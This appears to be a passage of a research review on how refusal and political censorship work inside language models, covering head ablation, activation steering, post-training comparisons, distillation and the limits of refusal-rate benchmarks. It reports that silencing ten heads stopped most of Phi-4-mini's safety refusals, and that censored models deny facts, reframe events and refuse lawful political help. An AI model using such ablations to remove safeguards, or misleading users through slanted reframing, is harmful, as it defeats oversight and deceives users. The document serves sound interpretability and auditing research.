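Frank found similar dependence in two other models. Silencing the trigger weakened three of five later heads in Phi-4-mini, by 6% to 16%, and two of three in Gemma 2-2B. In Gemma, it also changed the measured contributions of two heads in earlier layers, which the trigger can't have influenced. This happened because silencing a head alters the final hidden state, and with it the factor that rescales every component's contribution. These false changes were at most 0.001, while the changes in the later heads were between 0.003 and 0.010.

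The circuit of heads is also only part of the mechanism. MLP layers contributed about 23% of the direct push on the 120 varied pairs and 61% on prompts about a single topic. When Frank also swapped MLP activations, using a different internal measure, the strongest MLP layers had effects of 5.2 to 8.7, compared with about 2 for the trigger.

### From single heads to refusals

None of these measurements shows that silencing Qwen's trigger stops any refusals. The best evidence about actual answers comes from Phi-4-mini's responses to requests it refuses for safety reasons. Two people who didn't know which heads Frank had changed labelled 33 answers for each condition, and a third person settled their four disagreements.

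| Heads changed | Refusals out of 33 |
|---|---|
| None | 33 |
| The trigger | 32 |
| Five heads in the trigger's layer | 30 |
| Seven heads in one later layer | 30 |
| Ten heads across several layers | 8 |
| An older, mixed group of 26 heads | 14 |

Changing the trigger alone made almost no difference, while changing ten heads across layers stopped most refusals. Control over refusal therefore seems to be spread across the network. None of the conditions changed ten random heads, so general damage to the model could explain part of the drop in refusals. Damage can't easily explain the whole drop, because changing 26 heads had a smaller effect than changing ten. In Gemma 2-2B, changing the whole group of selected heads lowered refusals only from 30 out of 30 to 29.

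Backup components may also hide part of a single head's effect by compensating when that head is removed. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found such compensation between whole attention layers, and *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found incomplete compensation for individual heads in models of several sizes and families.

Many heads that each contribute a little would explain Qwen's swap results better than a few interchangeable triggers. If each of several heads could trigger a refusal alone, removing one would change little but inserting one would have a large effect, as *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves for a simplified network. In Qwen, inserting the trigger's activation had a smaller effect than replacing it, 0.3% against 1.1%.

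### Turning the topic signal up and down

Frank's steering experiment on the Tiananmen questions changed the topic signal itself, at the layer where Qwen3-8B encodes it. As the signal weakened, refusals fell steadily, reaching zero at a steering strength of 35. According to three AI judges, the responses went from refusals to evasive answers to factual ones.

The middle stage is the least certain. Frank checked the judges against human labels only for whether an answer was a refusal, and the judges missed some refusals. When one judge disagreed with the other two about a refusal, the other label was usually evasion. Some of the apparent evasions may therefore have been refusals, in which case the change from refusal to fact was more abrupt than it appears.

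Even without steering, the model's policy differed between topics. The judges labelled all eight answers about Hong Kong and all those about the origins of COVID as factual. For Tibet, they labelled four as factual and four as reframing. They were unanimous on only 45% of the answers they labelled as reframing, so the split for Tibet is approximate.

The signal strength needed to make the model refuse varied by category. At a strength of 50, the model refused 75% of the questions in the Xinjiang and internal party politics categories, and 50% of those on internet censorship. In the Hong Kong and Falun Gong categories, it never refused and reframed its answers instead.

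However, Frank strengthened the signal on the matched controls, not on the sensitive questions. For example, the control for "Is Xi Jinping a dictator?" is "Is Vladimir Putin a dictator?" The thresholds therefore describe how the model answers questions about other countries when it receives an added signal for Chinese political topics. They show that the same signal can lead to different kinds of answer, which is expected if the policy depends on context, but they don't show that the model has a separate threshold for Xinjiang. Each category also has only eight questions, so 75% and 50% differ by two answers.

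Steering also does not show that the signal acts through the trigger. An experimenter could test this by weakening the topic signal while holding the trigger's output at its normal value. If refusals still disappeared, the signal must have reached the output some other way.

Other steering experiments suggest that changes in what heads attend to play a small part. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) cites a result by Cheng and colleagues, who steered refusals while freezing all attention scores, which determine how much each head draws on each token. This lowered steering performance by only 8.83%, so steering apparently works mostly by changing the content that heads copy. Qwen's trigger could pass on an added signal in this way while still attending to punctuation rather than to a sensitive word.

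In Frank's preliminary comparison of 16 paired prompts, political questions produced higher activation at the trigger's layer in Chinese than in English, while harmless topics showed no difference. This supports the idea that a model can refuse more in Chinese because it encodes the question as more sensitive, even if it applies the same rule in both languages. More generally, when the form of the input changes, a model can still recognise the content without triggering its policy.

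### Twelve models, up to 72 billion parameters

In the version for ICML, a machine learning conference, Frank reports the same pattern of trigger and amplifiers in twelve models from six developers. According to the abstract, single heads play these roles in small models, while bands of heads across neighbouring layers play them in large ones. Four pairs of models allow a comparison between a smaller and a larger model from the same family.

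| Family | Parameters | Largest effect of changing one head | Necessity of the selected head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 2B to 9B | 1.015 to 0.129 | 8.4% to 1.9% |
| Phi-4 | 3.8B to 14B | 1.422 to 0.083 | 3.4% to 2.6% |
| Qwen2.5 | 7B to 72B | 0.906 to 0.016 | 2.4% to 1.3% |
| Qwen3 | 8B to 32B | 0.137 to 0.105 | 1.1% to 3.2% |

The third column gives the fall in L when Frank reverses the political component in one head's output. As model size increased, this fall shrank about 58-fold in Qwen2.5 but hardly at all in Qwen3. Some decline is expected because larger models have more heads. Qwen2.5-7B has 784 and the 72B model has 5,120, so the average head's contribution would be about 6.5 times smaller in the larger model.

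Necessity fell much less, and rose in Qwen3. The ICML abstract concludes that swaps are the only reliable audit of large models. But a swap score that stays above 1% is useful only if it identifies heads that control refusal, and Frank hasn't shown that it does in the larger models. The October 2026 revision describes nine of the twelve results as screens for candidate heads. Those nine lack the tests of later heads that Frank ran on Qwen3-8B, Phi-4-mini and Gemma 2-2B.

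Some of the nine candidates don't fit the proposed circuit. In Llama 3.2-3B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-72B, the selected head is in the last layer, so there are no later heads for it to trigger. In Llama 3.3-70B, the selected head's sufficiency was slightly negative, so it failed half of the test for a trigger.

The heads' positions also differ between generations of a model. Successive Qwen generations shared at most two of their top 20 heads, matched by layer and head number. This is a practical problem for anyone who wants to monitor one known head, but it is weak evidence that the mechanism changed. Qwen2.5-7B has 28 layers with 28 heads each, a different layout from Qwen3-8B's, so head 17 of layer 17 in one model has no special relation to the same-numbered head in the other.

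## Whether training changes the concept, the knowledge or the policy

There are three main hypotheses about how a chat model comes to refuse or slant its answers:

- **Added policy.** Post-training leaves encodings and knowledge alone and adds a policy that links them to certain kinds of answer. Frank favours this view.
- **Reshaped encoding.** Post-training changes the encodings themselves, for example by making a question register as more sensitive.
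- **Learned content.** The model picked up the slant from text, in the same way as it picked up everything else, and isn't withholding anything.

A refusal alone can't separate the first two, because a lower threshold for refusing and a higher encoded sensitivity have the same effect. A model that had read only the official account would repeat it whatever the threshold or the encoded value. Comparing a chat model with its base model, the version that has had only pretraining, can reveal more, because the hypotheses make different predictions:

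| | Added policy | Reshaped encoding | Learned content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model's answers | Not slanted | Not slanted | Already slanted, if the content came from pretraining |
| Encoding of the topic | Same before and after | Changes | No particular change |
| Facts missing from the answer | Still in the model | Still in the model | Never learned |

More than one hypothesis can be true of the same model. Post-training also uses text, so it can teach content as well as policy.

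### Facts and directions before and after post-training

The most direct test is to compare a model before and after post-training. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) does this with Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B.

Du and colleagues first looked for where each version stores simple facts. The model had to answer "TRUE" or "FALSE" to statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" or "The city of Seattle is in France". They copied one hidden state at a time from the true statement's run into the false statement's run, and measured how strongly the model then favoured "TRUE". They repeated this at every layer and token to map where the information mattered. Across seven sets of statements, the maps for Llama's base and post-trained versions correlated at 0.98 to 0.998.

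These correlations probably overstate the similarity. Before comparing the maps, Du and colleagues set the lower half of each map's range to zero, which hides small differences. The high values also fell on the same few tokens, mainly the subject, the object and the last token, as you would expect in any model that solves the task by reading those words. In two of the seven sets, the maps still differed by as much as half the full scale at a single location.

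Hidden states from the base model almost always worked when swapped into the post-trained model, but those from the post-trained model often failed in the base model. Post-training therefore seems to have kept the old encodings of these facts usable and added new ones. This result fits neither of the first two hypotheses exactly.

The direction separating true from false statements was very similar in the base and post-trained models, and steering along one model's direction also worked in the other. The refusal directions differed. The post-trained model's direction worked in the base model, but the base model's had little effect in the post-trained model.

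The base model must therefore already be able to turn the post-trained direction into a refusal. Post-training may mostly have taught the model to activate that direction when a request is harmful. A less interesting explanation is that the direction mainly promotes typical refusal words, as the reply-inversion test suggested. It could then work in any model with similar stored vectors for those words.

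These results support the added-policy hypothesis for knowledge in general, as does the finding that fine-tuning a model to accept harmful instructions barely changes its harmfulness signal. But Du and colleagues tested facts about things like cities, number comparisons and translations, which no developer has a reason to suppress, so the results can't show what happens to facts that a developer does want to suppress.

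Du and colleagues also describe a 2024 study of toxic language by Lee and colleagues. The study used direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour the better of two answers. After training, the model still had the vectors that promote toxic text, but many small changes across the network bypassed them.

Suppose a component promotes insults whenever the first number in the hidden state is above 1, and on some prompt that number is 1.6. If training changes four earlier layers so that each subtracts 0.2, the number falls to 0.8 and the component stays inactive, although its own weights have not changed. The model could still produce insults if something raised the number above 1 again.

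This example also shows that the line between policy and encoding depends on where the experimenter probes. Training changed the number the component receives but not the rule it applies. If that number encodes hostility, a probe on it would show a weaker encoding after training. But if hostility is also readable in an earlier layer, a probe there would show no change, and the subtractions would look like part of the policy.

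### Invented and real names change places

Galeone and colleagues compared Gemma 2-2B before and after instruction tuning, using the directions they had built from the stored vectors of typical opening words. The cosine between the detecting direction and the refusal direction was 0.1197 in the base model and 0.1200 in the tuned model. They conclude that pretraining fixed this geometry and tuning did not change it.

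This cosine does not depend on the hidden states, because both directions come from the stored vectors of just 15 words. The hidden states changed with tuning. In the base model, real names lay further along the detecting direction than invented ones, by 23.2 units on average, so the real names looked more doubtful. After tuning, invented names lay further along it, by 49.8 units. Galeone and colleagues suggest that alignment training moves activations relative to a fixed set of output vectors.

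This looks like a reshaped encoding, but it could equally be a new policy. The detecting direction also promotes cautious openings, and the 49.8-unit gap comes from the last layer, just before the model outputs a word. A state's position along the direction there roughly measures how likely the model is to open cautiously. The swap may therefore mean only that tuning made Gemma more likely to open cautiously after an invented name. Probing the middle layers of both versions for the difference between real and invented names would better test whether the encoding changed.

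Frank offers another possible case of a changed encoding. GLM-Z1 has the same architecture as GLM-4 but had extra training in reasoning. It scored higher on held-out political topics, and Frank concludes that the extra training sharpened the encoding. But the scores differ by only four prompts, and if the models were equally good, four differences would all favour the same model one time in eight.

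The averages over the middle layers are harder to dismiss, because GLM-Z1's must have been at least 94%, compared with 78.8% for GLM-4. The topic seems easier to read from GLM-Z1's middle layers. But both models have had post-training, so this isn't a before-and-after comparison, and it assumes they started from the same pretrained weights. GLM-Z1's Chinese answers were much more slanted than GLM-4's, which might be connected to the stronger encoding, but two models aren't enough to tell.

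### Chinese models before and after post-training

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) compares the base and post-trained versions of Qwen2.5. The method is to train the base model to reproduce the post-trained model's activations on harmless text, then look for prompts on which the two still differ. For Qwen2.5, the activations matched well except on politically sensitive questions about China, where they differed more than on any other group of prompts. For a pair of Llama 2 models, the activations differed less on those questions than on the average harmless prompt.

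The Llama comparison makes it unlikely that questions about China are simply hard to match. Something in Qwen's post-training affected these questions in particular, although the paper doesn't claim that Alibaba did this deliberately. The result doesn't distinguish between the first two hypotheses, because a hidden state contains both the model's encoding of the topic and the beginnings of its answer, and a change in either would make the activations differ.

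Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, compared the answers of seven pairs of base and post-trained models. The models read short accounts of disputes, for example one in which a country shoots down another's military aircraft after it enters its airspace. They then had to choose which country had acted more justifiably and, in a separate question, which had acted less justifiably. Bladon and Bent averaged over both orders of the countries' names and computed

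score = log(probability of choosing China / probability of choosing the other country)

with the sign arranged so that a positive score favours China. A score of 0 is neutral, and a score of 1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1. These are the English results for the four Chinese models:

| Model | Developer | Base | Post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Alibaba | −0.15 | +2.91 |
| Baichuan 2 7B | Baichuan | −0.25 | +0.17 |
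| GLM-4-9B | Zhipu | −1.47 | −0.10 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 01.AI | −0.47 | −0.72 |

On this test, the Qwen model that gave Frank mostly propaganda in Chinese had no pro-China slant before post-training. Its odds of favouring China were slightly below even, and they rose to about 18 to 1 afterwards.

The general pattern is weaker. After post-training, the three Western models moved away from China and three of the four Chinese models moved towards it, so six of the seven moved in the direction expected from their developer's home region. A split at least that uneven would happen by chance one time in eight. A second test, which also accounted for the size of the shifts, gave a p-value of 0.032. Only Qwen ended up clearly favouring China. GLM-4's base model behaved unlike the other six, and Bladon and Bent suspect that its training had already included some instructions.

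Frank's refusal counts don't show whether Yi slants its answers instead of refusing. Yi's score here shows no sign of a slant towards China, which slightly supports Frank's view that Yi has no policy of censorship. However, the score covers disputes over airspace and trade, which are not the topics that Chinese developers have to control.

Bladon and Bent acknowledge that a score near zero doesn't prove that a base model has no preference. The model may have absorbed a slant but fail to connect the story with the letters A and B. To exclude incoherent answers, they used only the 31 scenarios, out of 79, in which the preferred country reversed between the two questions in at least 70% of 42 combinations of model and language. But base models made up half of those combinations, so a scenario could pass even if base models failed it in 12 of their 21 combinations.

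The test also does not show whether Qwen withholds knowledge. Whether a country was justified in shooting down an aircraft is a judgement, so Alibaba's post-training could have given Qwen a preference without making it hide any fact from the user.

### Slant learned from state media

*State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the best evidence for learned content. The researchers searched CulturaX, a public collection of web text for training language models, for passages matching news scripted by the Chinese state or articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, a Communist Party study app. About 3.1 million Chinese-language documents (1.64%) matched. Among documents that mention political leaders or institutions, match rates reached 24%. A model trained on this collection would therefore get a good part of its Chinese text about politics from the state.

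To test the effect of Chinese state media articles, researchers gave Meta's Llama 2 13B additional pretraining on them. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate* that they chose this model because its original training data contained little or no Chinese state media. After only 6,400 documents, the retrained model's answers in Chinese were more pro-government than the original model's in nearly 80% of comparisons. If the training had had no effect, the figure would have been about 50%.

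Training on state-scripted news had a larger effect than training on other state media, which had a larger effect than ordinary Chinese web text. Learning more Chinese therefore can't explain the whole change. The effect also spread to questions in other languages, most strongly in languages with similar writing systems.

The experiment doesn't show how strong the effect is in ordinary pretraining, where state media are mixed in with everything else, because it concentrated thousands of these articles at the end of the model's training. The 80% figure measures how often the answer was more favourable, not by how much.

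A model may learn a slant as content without losing other knowledge. Osmonbekov reports that the original Llama called China an autocracy, while a version trained on 64,000 state-scripted examples called it democratic and cited the party's idea of "people's democracy". The retrained model may still contain most of what led the original to its answer. The learned-content hypothesis combines two claims, that the slant came from text and that the model contains no other account, and the Llama experiment supports only the first.

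The second claim is hard to defend for several of the Chinese models. GLM-Z1 gave accurate answers about Tiananmen in English, and censored models sometimes state the facts they usually deny. A model that had never learned these facts could do either only by luck.

For American models, learned content is a more natural explanation, because their developers have no obvious reason to favour Beijing. Waight and colleagues asked commercial models the same political questions in Chinese and English. Human annotators judged GPT-3.5's Chinese answer more favourable to the Chinese government in 75.3% of comparisons about China, and found no meaningful difference on other subjects. Osmonbekov reports that the Chinese answer was more favourable 68.8% of the time for Claude Sonnet, 84% for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude Opus. The researchers couldn't inspect or change these models' training data, so the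 evidence linking their answers to state media is indirect.

Bladon and Bent's data fit this account better than their paper's title suggests. All seven of their base models scored slightly higher for China in Chinese than in English, by 0.32 on average. After post-training the average difference was 0.52, but the increase wasn't statistically significant. Pretraining may therefore account for much of the effect of language, while post-training has more influence on a model's overall position. However, an AI model translated the scenarios into Chinese in the style of Xinhua, the state news agency, and the wording itself may have favoured China.

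A slant can also arise from accurate knowledge combined with an ordinary safety policy. Osmonbekov describes a report by Meta's Oversight Board, which asked ten commercial models to write political criticism. On average, they refused 34% of the requests about countries with restrictive speech laws and 14% of those about freer countries. Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for a protest flyer about Xi Jinping but wrote all five about Donald Trump. When Gemini 3 Pro refused requests about the kings of Thailand and Cambodia, its written reasoning nearly always mentioned criminal restrictions or laws against insulting the monarch. The model could have correctly learned that the criticism is illegal there and applied a general rule against helping with illegal acts, even though the tests were run from Australia.

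### What a student model inherits

In distillation, developers train a "student" model on the answers of a "teacher" model. If the teacher is censored, the student's answers can show how closely the censorship is tied to the rest of the teacher's behaviour.

DeepSeek-R1's censorship carries over only imperfectly to models distilled from it, according to *R1dacted* (2025), a study of more than 10,000 prompts that R1 censors. In July 2026, the company CTGT reported a case in which distilling DeepSeek V4 Flash into versions of OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS transferred none of the censorship. Its founder, Cyril Gorlla, describes the experiment in *Distilling DeepSeek into GPT-OSS doesn't transfer censorship. Try it*.

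CTGT wrote 152 matched pairs of questions, such as one about the Great Leap Forward, the Chinese campaign that led to mass famine, paired with one about the Holodomor, the Soviet famine in Ukraine. Four AI judges scored the answers from 0 to 100, and their scores correlated at 0.948 with human scores on a sample of 96. On the core political pairs, the teacher's scores for the Chinese and non-Chinese questions differed by 45 points. Every student's gap was within one point of its starting model's gap.

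But the students had learned only finance from DeepSeek, and none of their training examples touched on sensitive Chinese topics. All three hypotheses predict that they would stay uncensored, because the examples contained neither the teacher's slanted content nor its policy in operation. Albergotti (2026) notes in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* that the study also covers only one pairing of models and doesn't establish why the censorship failed to carry over.

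In *Open distillation of hereditary traits*, Conmy got the opposite result with training data that also seemed to contain almost nothing about China. The teacher, Qwen3.5-9B, denied about 44% of the documented facts in a set of questions on topics such as Tiananmen and the Uyghurs. The student, the base version of Llama 3.2-3B, was trained on Qwen's answers to 20,000 general prompts. A filter found only four examples on sensitive Chinese topics. With those removed, the student still denied about 35% of the facts, compared with about 1% for Llama before this training.

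The 1% may be too low a baseline, since a base model often continues the text instead of answering the question. The filter may also have missed something. Conmy mentions follow-up work suggesting that more general political content in the examples could be the cause.

Several differences could explain why Conmy's student inherited the censorship and CTGT's did not. Conmy used 20,000 prompts on many subjects, whereas CTGT's prompts covered only finance. CTGT's student, GPT-OSS, had also already been post-trained, so it had a way of answering political questions, while Conmy's student, a Llama base model, had to learn assistant behaviour entirely from Qwen. Earlier research suggested that traits pass through unrelated data mainly when teacher and student start from the same weights. That would explain CTGT's result but not Conmy's, because Qwen and Llama don't share starting weights.

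Conmy first tried a different student, the base version of Qwen3.5-9B, but found that it already censored a good deal. This is only weak support for learned content, because the "base" model was also unusually likely to identify itself as Qwen, which suggests that Alibaba had trained it on more than ordinary web text. Comparisons of models before and after post-training are reliable only if the "before" model hasn't already had similar training, and developers are increasingly making the distinction between the two less clear.

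In a further experiment, Conmy added 660 questions about China to the student's training set. When Qwen supplied the answers, the student's denial rate rose to 48%. When a more honest model, Google's Gemma 3 27B, answered the same questions, the rate fell close to that of honest models, about 5%, even though the student was still trained on Qwen's answers to the 20,000 general prompts.

One would expect such a large effect from so few examples if Llama already knew most of the facts and the examples mainly taught it a policy. But Gemma's answers contained facts about China, and Llama may have learned some of them. Training Llama on honest answers about Tiananmen and Tibet and then testing it on Xinjiang and Falun Gong would help separate the two explanations, because Llama could apply a policy of answering honestly to the new topics but could not have learned the facts about them from the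 training answers.

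## What refusal counts miss

Conmy's student model denied documented facts about Tiananmen and the Uyghurs. A model can deny facts without refusing to answer, so a count of refusals would have treated many of those denials as ordinary answers. Yet most safety benchmarks measure refusals, according to Frank.

### What a refusal rate measures

Yadav, Ortu and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?*, sort replies to political prompts into four groups: complete refusals, partial refusals (which mix an objection with some help), direct answers, and failures such as nonsense. They then calculate

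refusal rate = complete refusals / (complete refusals + partial refusals + direct answers)

Suppose a model gives 10 complete refusals, 20 partial refusals, 65 direct answers and 5 failures. Its refusal rate is 10/95, or 10.5%, whether the 65 answers are all accurate or all propaganda. Yadav and colleagues accept this limit and exclude selective framing and the rewriting of history from their study.

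Counting refusals suits the way developers first trained chat models. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) explain in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* that this training treated each prompt as either safe or unsafe, and taught the model to comply fully or refuse outright. If a model gives only those two kinds of answer, its refusal rate describes most of what it does with unsafe prompts.

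Refusals are also easy to find automatically because they tend to use stock phrases. Pan and Xu looked for six Chinese phrases, such as "sorry" and "I cannot", in replies of up to 100 characters. The results matched human and AI labels more than 90% of the time.

### Replies that pass as answers

A model can withhold something from the user in at least five ways without refusing.

A model can reframe a subject without refusing to discuss it. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* that a model described a column of tanks on Chang'an Avenue in Beijing as a military parade. A model can also leave out the main point. One model that Pan and Xu tested answered a question about internet censorship in China without mentioning the Great Firewall, which blocks foreign websites. Or a model can deflect, for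 example by referring someone to official channels when they ask for help with a petition.

A model can also say something false. When Pan and Xu asked about Wei Jingsheng, a democracy activist, one model replied that no official information in China identified him as a democracy activist. That reply contains none of the six phrases, so their rule doesn't count it as a refusal. Finally, a model can give partial help, for example by describing in general how car thieves work without giving instructions.

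These replies don't all have the same cause. An omission may just reflect missing knowledge, and the developer may have intended partial help.

Pan and Xu therefore also measured the length and accuracy of the replies to their 145 questions. The four Chinese models generally wrote shorter replies in Chinese than the other five models did, and their replies were still shorter on average when Pan and Xu excluded refusals. They called a reply completely inaccurate if it lacked the key parts of the correct answer. A reply about Gao Yu, for instance, had to mention that she is a journalist who was arrested. Between 8% and 22% of the Chinese models' replies were completely inaccurate, compared with 6% to 10% for the GPT models.

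Those ranges overlap, but refusals may hide part of the difference. BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, and 8.3% of its replies were completely inaccurate. If the 8.3% covers all replies and no refusal counts as inaccurate, then about 21% of the answers BaiChuan gave were completely inaccurate. A model can therefore look more accurate because it refuses more often. It can also look more open if it gives bad answers to questions it would otherwise refuse.

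Pan and Xu collected these replies through programming interfaces, so the replies may differ from what ordinary users see. When Pan and Xu tested Baidu's Ernie Bot manually, it sometimes responded to a question by suggesting a new topic and then erased the earlier conversation from the chat history.

### Three generations of Qwen

Frank argues that refusal counts are becoming less useful because reframing is replacing refusal. The main evidence comes from the four Qwen models that answered the 16 Chinese questions. The table lists these models in order of release, with their refusals and the AI judge's ratings (5 is the most slanted).

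| Model | Released | Refusals | Average reframing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | September 2024 | 1 of 16 (6.2%) | 4.33 |
| Qwen3-8B | April 2025 | 4 of 16 (25%) | 4.83 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | February 2026 | 0 of 16 | 5.00 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | February 2026 | 0 of 16 | 5.00 |

From the refusals alone, one might conclude that Alibaba had stopped censoring its models by 2026. The reframing scores suggest the opposite.

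But refusals in the table rose from one in the first model to four in Qwen3-8B before falling to none in Qwen3.5-4B, so they don't show a steady move away from refusal. Both changes also rest on very few replies. If chance alone had divided the five refusals between the first two models, Qwen3-8B would have had at least four of them about one time in six. The same kind of chance split between Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-4B would have given all four refusals to Qwen3-8B about one time in twenty.

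Frank's own screen of 46 models shows that small sets of questions can be misleading. It compared how often each model censored questions sensitive in China and matched questions about Western events. The difference for Moonshot's Kimi K2 was 88 percentage points with eight questions of each kind, but only 9 points with 32. The Qwen comparison used 16 questions, which is between these two sample sizes.

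Reframing was also common from the start. Nearly all of Qwen2.5-7B's Chinese replies were propaganda, so there was little room for reframing to increase in later models. This makes the series weak evidence that reframing replaced refusal, though it is still good evidence that a model can refuse very little and slant nearly everything it says on these topics.

The evidence for the newest models is weaker because nobody has checked the top score of 5.00 against human labels. The AI judge also marked two of Qwen3.5-9B's replies as resembling refusals, and counting them would raise its refusal rate from zero to 12.5%. A top score on 16 hostile questions doesn't mean a model slants every political answer. In the CEIAS experiment, which asked mostly about other countries, Qwen 3.5 was the least affected of the four Chinese models in Mandarin.

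In the follow-up paper, Frank reports a separate, exploratory test with 24 prompts. Refusals rose from 4% to 33% and then fell to zero, much as before, but the reframing score started at 2.62 instead of 4.33. How slanted Qwen2.5-7B appears evidently depends heavily on the questions.

### Describing sensitive pictures

Yang and colleagues ran a much larger test on nine vision-language models, which accept images as well as text. Seven of the models were Chinese. The researchers showed them pictures of politically sensitive subjects or, in one condition, only named the subject. They collected 21,708 replies in Chinese and English and scored each on six dimensions:

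- explicit refusal
- information integrity: whether the reply includes the expected facts and makes no false claims
- visual grounding: whether the description matches the picture
- state-aligned framing: whether the reply advances the Chinese government's narrative, which is reframing in the sense used here
- language consistency: whether the reply is in the language of the prompt
- length in characters

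Two AI judges scored everything except length. Three human experts labelled 200 of the replies. They agreed closely on refusals (0.97, where 1 is perfect agreement) but much less on reframing (0.39). The main judge identified only 44% of the replies that most of the experts considered reframed, so the reported reframing rates are probably too low.

The audit included four generations of Qwen, with 2,412 replies from each. The lengths in the table exclude refusals.

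| Model | Refused | Reframed | Median length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 9.0% | 4.8% | 203 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 5.4% | 7.2% | 328 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 2.0% | 21.4% | 893 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 4.6% | 33.0% | 806 |

Reframing rose with every generation, while refusals fell overall but increased again at the end. The test for a trend gave a p-value of 0.083, the lowest it can produce with four models, because only two of their 24 possible orders are a steady rise or a steady fall. A bigger problem is that the models also differ in size, and the last one has a different architecture.

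Most of the 28-point rise in reframing between Qwen2-VL, the oldest model, and Qwen3.5 must have come from prompts that Qwen2-VL had answered without reframing. Qwen2-VL refused 9% of the prompts, so even if Qwen3.5 had reframed its reply to every one of those, that would explain only 9 of the 28 points.

Newer models may recognise more of the people and places in the pictures, and a model can't reframe a dissident it hasn't identified. They also write about four times as much, which leaves more room for slant. Consistent with the first explanation, reframing rose from 9.8% to 36.5% when Yang and colleagues named a subject instead of showing it. Refusals also rose, from 1.4% to 25.0%, so refusals and reframing don't always move in opposite directions.

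Comparing languages within each model avoids these differences in size and architecture. Across all nine models, refusals were slightly less common in Chinese (3.4%) than in English (4.9%). Reframing was nearly three times as common in Chinese (16.0% against 5.9%), and the rate was higher in Chinese for every model. Counting only refusals would make the models seem slightly more open in Chinese.

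Omissions in the audit are also hard to interpret, because most prompts asked only for a description of the picture, and a model could easily leave out the history without censoring anything. About 85% of all replies failed on information integrity, mostly by leaving out expected facts, and the two non-Chinese models failed slightly more often than the Chinese ones. Among reframed replies, 57% of failures involved invented or relabelled facts, compared with 13% among other replies.

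### Requests for political help

In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked models for help with lawful, peaceful political activity. They set each request in China, in a foreign democracy and in an invented place, changing only the city names and the word for the government. In English, four Chinese models refused 86% of the requests set in China, 24% of those in the foreign democracy and 28.5% of those in the invented place.

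Counting refusals works fairly well for the English answers, because only 2% of them deflected. When Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment in Chinese, 23% of the answers deflected, for example by referring the user to official channels or adding so many qualifications that they gave little direct help.

The gap in refusals between requests about China and requests about the foreign democracy was about 62 points in English but only about 20 in Chinese. Counting deflections as failures to help widens the Chinese gap, so someone who counted only refusals might underestimate how much the models distinguish between the two countries in Chinese. The gap is still smaller than in English, so deflection explains only part of the difference between the languages. The Chinese figures are preliminary because two AI reviewers coded the answers and nobody has yet settled their disagreements. For the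 main experiment, AI coding agreed closely with human coding on a sample of 480 responses.

The Chinese models also refused 42% of the English requests that criticised a government but didn't involve mobilising people. Liu and colleagues then asked the models, in Chinese, to classify requests by whether they involved mobilisation. Three of the four models correctly labelled 95% of the critical requests as not involving it. The fourth, Doubao, declined to classify some of the requests. The other three can evidently distinguish criticism from mobilisation, but their refusals don't consistently follow that distinction. The comparison is only approximate because the two tests used different languages.

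### Safe completions

A model might refuse less without becoming fully compliant for reasons other than censorship. In August 2025, Yuan and colleagues described how OpenAI had trained GPT-5 to give the most useful answer it safely can, which OpenAI calls a safe completion.

The method addresses a weakness in refusal training. OpenAI's earlier model o3 fully answered a technical question about igniting fireworks, but refused a request for the same information when the wording sounded more suspicious. Safe-completion training judges the answer instead of the user's apparent intent:

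reward = helpfulness × safety

Both scores run from 0 to 1. A complete but dangerous answer might score 1 × 0 = 0, and a flat refusal might score 0 × 1 = 0. General guidance without the dangerous details might score 0.6 × 1 = 0.6. The refusal earns no more than the dangerous answer, so training pushes the model towards safe, partial help. If even partial help would be unsafe, the model should decline, briefly explain why, and offer alternatives.

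A refusal count can misjudge a model's response to a harmful prompt in two ways. General guidance counts as compliance, so it may look like a safety failure. A refusal with a page of useful alternatives counts the same as "I can't help with that", although a rule with a length limit, like Pan and Xu's, would not count the longer response as a refusal.

OpenAI compared two versions of a model that differed only in their safety training. Human reviewers judged 90% of the answers from the safe-completion version to be safe, against 87% for the version trained to refuse. They found the safe-completion version more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the other in 30%. OpenAI was testing its own method, but the reviewers didn't know which version wrote each answer and didn't see the company's safety policy.

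Other developers are moving in the same direction. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of research on training models to give explanations and safer alternatives instead of bare refusals.

Safe completions and censorship can both lower a refusal rate, but they can differ in whether the user can tell that information is missing. GPT-5's reply to the fireworks question began by stating which details it would not give. A model that calls a detention camp a training centre gives no such notice.

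### Why refusal rates are still useful

Refusal rates are easy to measure. Pan and Xu collected more than 100,000 replies in Chinese, far too many for people to read, but a keyword search can sort them with almost no effort. Anyone who applies the same rule to the same replies gets the same number, whereas an AI judge may give different scores after an update. People also agree much more about what counts as a refusal than about what counts as reframing.

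A high refusal rate can be strong evidence, especially when the experimenter changes only one thing about the request. Liu and colleagues showed that the Chinese models' policy depends on the country without having to judge whether any answer was slanted. A low rate is much less informative, because it rules out only one of the ways a model can withhold an answer.

Even a simple count of refusals can be wrong. In Yang and colleagues' audit, a keyword rule detected 73% of the explicit refusals but only 4.6% of the reframed replies. Frank applied a deliberately cautious automatic rule to Qwen3-8B's answers to 120 political questions and counted 9 refusals (8%). Two people who independently read the same answers counted 22 (18%) and 44 (37%).

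## Measuring the policy without counting refusals

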